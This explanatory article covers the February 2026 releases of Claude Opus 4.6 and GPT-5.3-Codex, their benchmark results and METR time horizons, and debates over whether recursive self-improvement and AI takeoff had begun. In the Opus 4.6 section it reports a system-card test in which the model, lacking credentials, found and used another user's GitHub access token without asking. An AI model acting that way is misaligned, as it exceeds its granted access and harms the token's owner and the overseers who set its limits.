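# The February 5, 2026 releases of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex and the claim that recursive self-improvement had begun

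## The two models released on February 5, 2026

On Thursday, February 5, 2026, two American AI companies each released a new model with an emphasis on writing software. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Both are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks.

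Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT‑5.3‑Codex drew unusual attention because of what people said about how they were built. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described the model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". In *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) greeted the pair with "Welcome to recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means that AI improves AI, and the improved AI is then better at making the next improvement. Whether it had begun depends on how much of the work AI did in building these models, and on whether that help makes each new model easier to build than the last.

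Both companies intended their model to work as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor and a command line (a window for typing instructions to the computer). The software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions is called a harness. Anthropic's harness for programmers is Claude Code. OpenAI's is Codex, and OpenAI also uses that name for the models it trains for the harness.

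### The order of release and the rivalry that week

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 first, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex less than an hour later, according to Tech Brew's *A heated rivalry* (2026). The Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) put the two releases "within minutes of each other", and bloggers' estimates of the gap range from about 15 minutes to about 45. Because Opus 4.6 came out first, Anthropic's announcement compared it with GPT-5.2, which was no longer OpenAI's best coding model by the time most people read the comparison.

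The companies had been competing publicly since Monday, when OpenAI released a Codex app for Mac. On Tuesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had hired the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. On Wednesday Anthropic unveiled Super Bowl commercials mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, which Altman called "funny" but "clearly dishonest", as Fortune (2026) reported. On Thursday OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for companies to build and manage agents, a few hours before Opus 4.6 came out.

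In a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, cited by VentureBeat, about 77% of companies used OpenAI's models in production in January 2026 and about 40% used Anthropic's, up from almost none in March 2024. Anthropic's Claude Code had reached annualized revenue of $1 billion within six months of its general release. Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026) credited Anthropic with "a firm grasp of the mindshare" among programmers before February 5, thanks to Claude Code running on the previous Opus model. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, wrote that OpenAI believed it had finally pulled ahead in coding with GPT-5.3-Codex.

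On the Tuesday of that week, a selloff cut $285 billion from the value of software, financial and asset-management stocks, partly because investors feared that new Anthropic plug-ins for legal and other office work would hurt established software firms. After Opus 4.6 came out, shares in the data provider FactSet fell 10%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*. Both companies therefore had strong commercial reasons to release something that week, so the shared release date is weak evidence about how fast AI was speeding up their research.

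### Claude Opus 4.6

Opus was then the top tier of Anthropic's Claude models, and version 4.6 came out a little over two months after version 4.5. The most visible change was a larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. This is measured in tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. The window grew from 200,000 tokens in Opus 4.5 to 1 million in Opus 4.6, though the larger window was in beta. Opus 4.6 could also write up to 128,000 tokens in one response, double the earlier limit.

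Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test in which the model must retrieve eight pieces of information hidden in a million tokens of text. Sonnet 4.5, a smaller and older Claude model, scored 18.5%. But retrieval is easier than reasoning, and *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Opus 4.6 worse than Opus 4.5 at reasoning over long documents, following instructions, and avoiding made-up answers.

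Anthropic kept the price at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, with a surcharge for prompts longer than 200,000 tokens. A user's bill could still change, because a feature Anthropic named adaptive thinking let the new model adjust how long it reasoned before answering. Mowshowitz noted that with this feature on, Opus 4.6 cost about 60% more to run through Artificial Analysis's tests.

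Agent teams, which Anthropic added to Claude Code as a research preview, are the feature most relevant to AI building AI. A user can start several agents that work in parallel and coordinate with one another. Anthropic recommended agent teams for jobs that split into independent parts and involve more reading than writing, such as reviewing a large codebase.

For Anthropic's engineering blog, Nicholas Carlini set 16 Opus 4.6 agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run, from scratch. The agents had no internet access, and each ran in a loop, picking up a new task as soon as it finished the last. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The computing cost $20,000. Opus 4.5 had managed a working compiler, but not one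 that could handle any large real project.

It is doubtful how far this generalizes, and some of the sharpest doubts Mowshowitz collected came from people who were impressed. Ajeya Cotra pointed out that Carlini had written an elaborate set of tests and improved them midway, and asked how much work that had taken. Buck Shlegeris called the project "very cherry-picked" because a compiler is the kind of program where one would expect language models to give the largest speed-ups. A compiler has a precise specification and can be tested at every step to check whether the agents' code works, both of which most research lacks.

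Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with a 212-page system card, a document in which a company reports its tests of what a new model can do and how safely it behaves. The card describes behavior that Anthropic considered "overly agentic". In one test, researchers asked the model to submit a code change on the site GitHub without giving it the necessary credentials. The model found another user's access token and used it without asking anyone.

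### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had sold its coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, alongside the more general GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex merged the two, adding the general model's reasoning and knowledge of professional work to the coding model's skill at programming. OpenAI presented it as an agent for nearly everything that developers and other professionals do on a computer, including making spreadsheets and slide decks. Users could also redirect it mid-task without it losing context.

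GPT-5.3-Codex ran 25% faster than its predecessor for Codex users. OpenAI attributed this to improvements in its infrastructure and the software that serves the model, so the figure measures how quickly answers arrive, not how quickly OpenAI does research. Altman added that the model needed less than half as many tokens as GPT-5.2-Codex for the same tasks, which would save users more time than the 25% speedup.

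At launch, GPT-5.3-Codex was available only in Codex, where people with a paid ChatGPT plan could use it in the app, on the command line, in a code editor or on the web. For security reasons, OpenAI held back access through the API, which lets other companies' software call a model directly and in bulk. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the release as the first that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, a level in its safety policy that calls for extra safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, but could not rule it out. The company monitored use, gave vetted security professionals wider access, and offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. On February 9, Altman announced that the model was rolling out to the coding tools Cursor, GitHub and VS Code.

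Because the API was delayed, outside testers could not run their usual tests on GPT-5.3-Codex. Mowshowitz complained in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that readers mostly had to accept OpenAI's choice of what to show. OpenAI's system card was also much shorter than Anthropic's, at 33 pages.

### What the scores show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The table shows the main scores from the two launches beside those of each model's predecessor. All the scores are the companies' own figures, taken from OpenAI and Mowshowitz except for Opus 4.6's 65.4%, which comes from TechInformed. A dash marks a test with no comparable figure.

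| Benchmark | What it tests | Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | GPT-5.2-Codex → GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real Python software | 80.9% → 80.8% | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder software engineering tasks in four programming languages | – | 56.4% → 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Completing whole tasks on the command line | – → 65.4% | 64.0% → 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Everyday tasks on a visual desktop, using mouse and keyboard | 66% → 73% | 38.2% → 64.7% |
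| BrowseComp | Finding obscure information online | 68% → 84% | – |

The top two rows show the tests closest to a programmer's daily work of changing existing code, and on these neither new model did measurably better than the one it replaced. Anthropic got Opus 4.6 up to 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified with a short prompt asking for more tool use and more care with unusual cases, but that is still only half a point above Opus 4.5. Mowshowitz read the flat score both as a bad sign about the model and as a good sign that Anthropic was not training to the test. The second reading is plausible, but the score is still flat. OpenAI did reach its score on SWE-Bench Pro with fewer tokens than before.

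GPT-5.3-Codex made its large gains on benchmarks where a model has to operate a computer over many steps, rising 13 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and more than 26 on OSWorld-Verified. The Terminal-Bench gain also put it ahead of the field. Anthropic had just announced that Opus 4.6 held the highest score, 65.4% at its "max effort" setting. Within the hour, OpenAI's model beat that by 12 points, a margin that The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself* called significant by current standards.

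The OSWorld jump is the largest in the table, but it is less impressive than it looks because it only brought OpenAI roughly level with Anthropic's previous model, which scored 66%. Opus 4.6 reached 72.7%, about the same as people, who score around 72%. Both companies used the "Verified" version of OSWorld, so their figures are comparable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) specifies this for its own scores in a correction dated February 6.

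Results on office work are similarly split. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, GPT-5.3-Codex matched or beat the human professional's work 70.9% of the time, the same rate as GPT-5.2. On Artificial Analysis's version of the test, Opus 4.6 scored 144 Elo points higher than GPT-5.2, equivalent to winning about 70% of direct comparisons.

So the size of the step depends heavily on the test, and broad indexes that average many tests suggest a moderate one. The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single capability score. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives the model 156, compared with 152 for Opus 4.5 and 157 for an OpenAI model from December 2025. That placed Opus 4.6 second among the 155 models Epoch tracked at the time. Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 4.6 first on its own index, with 53 points to GPT-5.2's 51. For agentic coding,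 Mowshowitz judged the two new models competitive with each other and advised serious users to try both.

Percentages like these cannot exceed 100, and it is hard to say what a gain of ten points means for someone's work. Researchers therefore also measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a four-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take such a person four hours. The measure has no built-in maximum, so it is better suited to comparing models over several years.

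These scores are no longer current. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4.8*). OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March (GPT-5.4 Thinking system card, 2026) and had moved on to GPT-6 models by September (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*). Opus 4.6 now ranks 37th of the 240 models on Epoch AI's list.

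## What "recursive self-improvement" means

The scores do not settle whether recursive self-improvement had begun, because that depends on what the phrase means. Even within Anthropic, people in 2026 used it both for something already under way and for something that had not happened yet.

### From Good's machine to Yudkowsky's

The statistician I. J. Good published the original argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and those could design better ones still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), quotes the passage and notes that many people have since questioned that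 certainty.

Good's argument shows that a machine better than people at everything would be better than people at designing machines, but not how much better each new machine would be. Suppose each generation's gain is half the size of the one before. The gains add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never passes 2, so progress levels off even though every machine designs a better one. To get an explosion, Good needed something like what the philosopher David Chalmers later called the proportionality thesis, which says that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

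Good also assumed a machine that already outperforms people at everything, so his argument doesn't cover a model that writes code while people decide what to build, which was roughly the situation in February 2026.

Yudkowsky was using the phrase "recursive self-improvement" by 2001. In late 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson debated in blog posts how quickly AI might improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts. In the posts, Yudkowsky defined the phrase as "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms", where the algorithms are the procedures it thinks with. This definition is narrower than Good's idea, which allows a machine to build a separate, better machine.

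He explained the difference with two programming jobs. An AI that writes a chess program doesn't get any better at thinking. But if it writes a better version of the algorithm it uses to store and retrieve its own memories, it can install the new version and start the next job with a better memory.

Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest collects the same amount every year, so total returns grow in a straight line (*y* = *mt*, where *m* is the yearly payment and *t* the number of years). If the investor buys more bonds with the interest instead, growth is proportional to the total so far (*dy/dt* = *my*), and the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky used these equations to show why past trends might be a poor guide once the output of a process feeds back into it, but he did not think anyone could describe a real self-improving AI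 by solving equations like these.

But feedback does not guarantee growth. One of Yudkowsky's examples was EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb. The modified rules worked noticeably better and produced a few further modifications before the process stalled. He expected a self-improving AI to "either flatline or blow up", because steady growth at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

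Hanson doubted that the feedback was so new. He argued that tools have always helped people make better tools, and that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. His main example was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, but it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that "inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry," since better tools and methods had left the human brain as it was.

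AI development in 2026 partly fits each side of this debate. A company whose engineers use a model to write software looks a lot like Engelbart's team. But the company uses that software to make a new model that does more of the thinking, which Engelbart's tools never did.

### How much people do, and whether the gains compound

The two questions behind the phrase, how much of the work people still do and whether the gains compound, can have different answers.

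People can be involved in AI development to different degrees. In AI-assisted development, at one end of the range, people build a new model and use existing AI for part of the work. In autonomous AI development, at the other end, an AI system designs, trains and tests its successor without people doing or directing the work. Most of what the companies described in 2026 falls between the two, closer to AI-assisted development.

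Yudkowsky explained compounding using the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Each neutron leads to an average of *k* new neutrons. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows by itself if *k* is above 1. In the Chicago reactor, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes.

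For AI, *k* stands for how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky sketched three cases:

- **Below 1:** Each gain costs far more effort than the last, and progress fizzles.
- **Slightly above 1:** AI gradually speeds up growth across the economy, and no single system dominates. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Far above 1:** An AI improves itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind.

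The speed of growth also depends on how long each cycle takes. The Chicago reaction was slow only because it depended on a small share of neutrons that are released late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same *k* on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. When an AI model takes months to train and release, the cycle is slow by comparison, whatever its *k*.

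Many definitions address only one of the two questions. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, addresses compounding. It distinguishes an agent that makes one improvement after another from an agent that gets better at making improvements, and says the second gains exponentially more with each step. EURISKO is a counterexample to the claim of exponential gains, since it improved its own way of improving and still stalled. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* addresses human involvement, describing recursive self-improvement as AI autonomously building better versions of itself.

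Either could happen without the other. An AI could build its successor without help, with each successor improving less on the last, or people could stay in charge of a process that keeps accelerating. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from later in 2026, describes a scenario of the second kind, in which efficiency gains compound while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. Anthropic thought this was probably where things were heading.

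But human involvement does limit compounding. If people do a tenth of the work and never get faster at it, even infinitely fast AI doing the rest can speed up the whole only tenfold. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic had already run into it when Claude began writing much more code and human review of that code became a bottleneck. For gains to keep compounding over many generations, people have to either get faster or do a shrinking share of the work.

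### How people used the phrase in 2026

Among people at the AI companies, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, used the term most broadly. He told TIME that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is "a present phenomenon", as Transformer reported in March. In that sense, the term only requires that AI do some of the work of making better AI, and nobody seriously disputed that this was happening at Anthropic.

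*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of self-improving AI, uses a similarly broad definition. It covers cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it. The AI may modify itself or build an entirely new system, and progress may explode, speed up by some fixed multiple, or soon fizzle out. This breadth suits a paper that compares those outcomes, because it doesn't assume any of them in advance, but it makes the definition a poor test of whether recursive self-improvement began in February 2026. The paper's examples of AI contributing to AI research include a 2016 project that used AI to find better ways of training neural networks and a 2022 project in which AI designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices. If those count, recursive self-improvement began about ten years before Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out.

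Anthropic's definition is much stricter. Its essay reserves the phrase for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds, "We are not there yet." The essay later refers to "full recursive self-improvement", which suggests that there might also be a partial kind. In the full kind, people mostly oversee and check the work, and the pace of progress depends on compute (the processing power for training models and running experiments) and on how fast AI finds ways to use it more efficiently.

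So Hubinger and his employer did not contradict each other. They could agree completely about what Claude did at Anthropic and still give opposite answers about whether recursive self-improvement had begun.

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark avoids some of this confusion with the explicit term "no-human-involved AI R&D". He thought this more likely than not by the end of 2028. His definition closely matches the one in Anthropic's essay, which he co-wrote with Marina Favaro. Both definitions concern what an AI system *could* do, so a company might have a system that meets them and still keep people in charge of every training run.

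Clark also separated engineering from research. He thought AI could already automate much, perhaps all, of engineering, which includes writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks. He was less sure about research, which sometimes requires a new idea, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But he argued that such ideas are rare and that most progress comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and repairing it, so even an uncreative AI could advance the field, though more slowly. If Clark is right, AI could reach full autonomy without much originality. But the gains might not compound, because a system that only does routine work might run out of routine improvements to make.

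OpenAI was vaguer, writing of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its current systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about how the phrase spread after Anthropic's essay. The article reports that many observers stressed the distance between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that manage the whole effort themselves. That is a fair objection to anyone who equates the two. But the article's own standard is a loop that continues "ad infinitum" once it starts, and no real process could meet that standard. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that even researchers whose equations go to infinity expect reality to depart from the equations at some point.

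### A test from a reader

A reader of Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter proposed a more practical test in the comments under issue AI #155. The reader was frustrated by statements about what percentage of a new model the previous model had written, which left it unclear what the AI had actually done. He or she suggested asking three things about any supposed case of self-improvement:

- Who sets the objective?
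- Who proposes the change?
- Who authorizes deployment?

The reader also asked whether the human input needed for each unit of improvement is falling toward zero.

The three "who" questions are useful because they have factual answers, and because AI can take over one role long before the others. According to Anthropic, by May 2026 people still set the goals for engineering work but no longer had to supply the method. Claude proposed many of the changes to the company's code and had a part in approving them, since an automated Claude reviewer checked every proposed change before it went in. People also reviewed code.

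Human input per unit of improvement is harder to measure because there is no agreed unit. Opus 4.6 clearly improved on Opus 4.5 on OSWorld-Verified, but not on SWE-bench Verified. The ratio can also fall for reasons that have little to do with compounding. If a company halved its research staff and still released equally good models at the same pace, it would need half as much human input for each improvement, but its progress would not be any faster. The reader's fuller formulation addresses this by also requiring that a system's improvements raise its *rate* of future improvement.

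Another commenter objected that human oversight comes in degrees and will probably shrink smoothly as AI does more of the work. The reader agreed and proposed a rough scale for the AI's role, from saving researchers time, to optimizing something within a fixed specification, to rewriting the specification, to rewriting the process that produces specifications.

### Four hard cases

The definitions differ most clearly on borderline cases. The table classifies four of them, and its last column shows whether the change makes the next improvement easier, that is, whether improvements compound.

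| Case | Broadest sense | Yudkowsky's 2008 sense | AI can build its successor unaided | Makes the next improvement easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An optimizing compiler run on its own code | No, it isn't AI | Yes, but it flatlines | No | No |
| An agent that rewrites its harness but not its weights | Yes | Arguably | No | Possibly, up to a limit |
| AlphaEvolve speeding up the training of Gemini | Yes | No | No | Slightly, by saving compute |
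| A model that debugs the training of its next version | Yes | No | No | Slightly, by saving time |

**An optimizing compiler** rearranges a programmer's code while translating it, so that the resulting program runs faster. A compiler is itself a program, so programmers can run it on its own code. Yudkowsky used this as his simplest example of self-improvement that stops after one step. The compiler might become 50% faster the first time and gain nothing after that, because the faster version still applies the same optimizations. No person is involved in finding the speedup, so the example also shows that automating a step isn't enough to make gains compound.

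**An agent that rewrites its harness.** A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, so an agent can edit it like any other program. When the reader who proposed the test asked for a concrete case of self-improvement, someone replied with a developer's account of an agent that had worked on its own code overnight and cut its running costs by 98%. The reader was impressed but didn't think it counted, because the agent had improved the harness and not the model.

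Yudkowsky's definition makes this less clear-cut. His example was an AI that improves the way it stores and retrieves memories, and in today's agents the harness often does part of that job. An agent with a better memory could well make a better next change to the harness. But the unchanged weights limit how good the agent's ideas can be, so progress would probably level off until a new model came along. Lower running costs help only indirectly, by letting the agent make more attempts for the same money.

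In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Gemini models. The models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and AlphaEvolve uses the best versions as the starting point for more changes. One program it improved was part of the software for training Gemini, so Gemini models helped speed up the training of Gemini models.

This is more literally a loop than most AI-written code, and it is probably the best early example of recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. On the reader's ladder, it is optimization within a fixed specification, because people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. It also falls far short of the strict definitions, because making one part of training faster is a small piece of designing a successor.

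Whether the gain compounds depends on what Google does with it. Faster training frees up compute, which Google could use for a larger model or more experiments. Those might make the next Gemini better at finding speedups, but faster training alone does not. Even then, AlphaEvolve needs problems whose answers a computer can score. Clark considers low-level code that runs AI calculations on chips unusually well suited to AI because the results are easy to check. Gains on such code are weak evidence about work that is harder to score, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

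"Recursive self-improvement" can mean that a model debugs its successor's training. OpenAI said early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex did some debugging during that model's development. Anthropic described a similar case in detail but didn't say which models were in training. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimated that it would normally have taken two to three days.

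This is AI-assisted development, the lowest level on the scale. A person noticed the problem, set the objective and decided to use the model. The gains could still compound slowly if this help brought the next model out sooner and that model was better at debugging. But the effect of any one incident is small. If a fix like this one had brought Opus 4.6 forward by the full two or three days, it would have shortened the two-month gap since Opus 4.5 by at most 5%.

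## The case for calling the day a turning point

Several writers who follow AI closely thought that AI's contributions had added up to something historic by February 5, 2026, even though a single debugging session saves a few days at most. Most of them published their case within a week.

### What the commentators wrote

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made the boldest claim about the date itself. In a Free Press column of February 8, *An AI Breakthrough that Will Go Down in History* (2026), he argued that the day was historic because AI had done much of the programming behind the two models, though he granted that the amount of human guidance was debatable. His main evidence was what Anthropic insiders said about how much of the company's code Claude writes, so it is relevant that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which he disclosed.

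Cowen posted a long excerpt from the column on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title *Recursive self-improvement from AI models*, so the two pieces make a single argument. In the excerpt he stressed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex less than two months after its previous Codex model, and he expected the gaps between releases to keep shrinking as each model helped more with the next. But he also expected delays, because people would still have to guide the models, lawyers might have to approve each release, and safety testing, energy and compute would take time and money.

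Mowshowitz replied that those human bottlenecks would not last long if AI really was improving itself. He saw the start of "a slow takeoff that could rapidly turn into a fast one". Takeoff is the period when AI progress speeds up because AI contributes to it. He also put "Welcome to Recursive Self-Improvement" in the title of AI #155, an issue of his weekly newsletter.

*Something Big Is Happening* (2026), a viral essay by Matt Shumer, the chief executive of the startup OthersideAI, brought the argument to a much wider public. Fortune ran it on February 11 as *Something big is happening in AI*. Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when only a few people were talking about a virus that would disrupt everyone's life within weeks. He described telling an AI in plain English what to build, leaving for hours, and returning to find the work done better than he could have done it. He also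 repeated OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself".

Shumer runs an AI company and invests in AI, and his experience building apps is little evidence of how Anthropic or OpenAI build models. But many programmers recognized what he described. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026), the releases set off "something of an online existential crisis among software engineers", with his essay at the center of it. Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier replied on February 20 in a Fortune commentary, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), whose headline begins with the same words as his essay. In the full headline, the only point of agreement with Shumer is that something big is happening.

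The newsletter Transformer was more restrained. Its article *Going in blind*, published the day after the releases, called the two models "remarkably capable" but "squarely on the trend", and described the age of recursive self-improvement as "increasingly close" rather than already here. The article focused more on testing. Opus 4.6 had done so well on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that the company could no longer use them to track progress, and both companies repeatedly admitted in their system cards that they could not rule out some danger. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the newsletter's readers that this was urgent because "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in."

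### Dean Ball's two essays

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, published *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* on February 5. The timing was a coincidence, not a reaction to the two models. Ball expected AI companies to automate large parts of their research and engineering during 2026, and thought this would probably be the most important development in AI over the coming year. But he argued that it was unlikely to happen in "one recognizably discrete event", that in an important sense it was already under way, and that nearly all of it would happen out of public view.

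Ball asked readers to grant him four things:

- AI research consists largely of tasks such as speeding up software and running experiments.
- Much of that work comes down to writing software.
- Models are getting quite good at it.
- The companies are serious about automating their research, and their staff are telling the truth when they say AI writes much of their code.

He did not try to prove these points, and he admitted that models were weak at running experiments over several days and even weaker at coming up with interesting hypotheses. But he argued that they might not need to do either well, because a brilliant researcher with many automated juniors could test far more ideas than before.

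*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* followed in Hyperdimensional on February 12, 2026, and FAI's copy has the same date. By then Ball could cite OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex as an example of automation already happening, though he called it "the early stages". Most of the essay deals with what governments should do while the size of the effect is unknown.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required large AI developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, including risks from models they used only internally. Neither law gave outsiders a way to check that the companies followed their plans. Ball compared this to making Walmart publish its accounts in a world without auditors. Within a day of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and no trusted body existed to settle the dispute. Ball took no side because he was advising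 an organization writing a report on the law.

Ball proposed private bodies that would verify companies' safety claims, with federal agencies overseeing them. They would not necessarily need a new law, because an insurer could make verification a condition of covering an AI company. He thought the plan could fail if the industry captured the verifiers, the cost kept new companies out, or verification became box-ticking. He disclosed that he advised two organizations in this field and owned a small stake in one of them, an AI insurance startup.

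### The argument in four steps

The case for February 5 as a turning point rests on four premises:

- AI did much of the work of building the two models.
- The models were a large advance and came quickly.
- AI's work is the reason for that advance.
- The effect will grow, because the new models will do more of the work on the next ones.

Cowen and Mowshowitz argued for something close to all four. Ball's first essay supports the general idea that AI is taking over AI research, but it can't support claims about these models. Transformer accepted that the models were impressive but did not find them ahead of trend.

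The premises support the argument only when taken together. If AI did a lot of the work but the result was an ordinary step forward, then its help made no visible difference to the pace. If the step was unusually large for some other reason, such as a bigger training budget, it isn't evidence of AI improving AI. The size of the advance and its cause are therefore good tests of the argument, and outsiders could examine both without access to either company's records.

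### Whether the models were a large advance

The releases came quickly, but so had earlier ones. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, though Mowshowitz put the gap at less than two months. OpenAI had released several GPT-5.1 models in November and a new Codex model on December 18. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the model people considered the best changed five times around November 2025 alone.

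For the size of the step, the most widely cited evidence comes from METR, which measures time horizons. It gives a model about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and lets it try each one several times. METR also measures or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

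Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The number *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is one half.

METR added both models to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on February 20, according to its update log. Cowen, Mowshowitz, Ball and Shumer had all published by then, so none of them could have relied on METR's figures for the two models.

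METR's first estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon, about 14.5 hours, was well above the existing trend. Three weeks earlier, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, so the horizon had grown about 2.7-fold in the 73 days between the two models' releases. METR found that the longest horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, a rate that would give about 1.5-fold growth over 73 days. The faster rate since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, would give about 1.8-fold growth.

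The result surprised forecasters. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, one forecaster recalled guessing that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster concluded that this guess was too low after seeing a figure of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 so early in the year, but did not take the exact number literally.

GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such jump. METR estimated its time horizon at about 6.5 hours, according to Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex hits 6.5-hour task success horizon per METR analysis*, only a fifth longer than that of Opus 4.5, released in November. Aigazine made the common mistake of reading this number as the time within which the model finishes half its tasks. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Of the two models said to mark the turning point, then, Opus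 4.6 was far above METR's trend and GPT-5.3-Codex was somewhat below it.

### How far to trust the 12 hours

METR revised the Opus 4.6 figure within two weeks. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too shallow and lengthened the 50% horizon for strong models. METR removed the penalty on March 3, and the Opus 4.6 estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. Later writers, including Anthropic, cite this figure as 12 hours.

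METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then examined how much the number depends on other modelling choices. The table shows the results.

| How METR analyzed the results | Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| First estimate, February 20 | about 14.5 hours |
| After the March 3 correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
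| Adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths | about 8 hours, very uncertain |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Oddly, the model's 50% horizon drops from 12 hours to 9 when METR assumes it did better on easy tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person a few minutes, and the curve can only account for those failures by sloping gently, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% sooner. The same change nearly doubled the model's 80% horizon, to just over two hours. Under the original estimates, the model could do 12-hour tasks half the time, but only tasks of about an hour four times out of five.

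In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other lengths are estimates, and METR suspects that many of the longest are too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might cut the best models' time horizons by around 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%.

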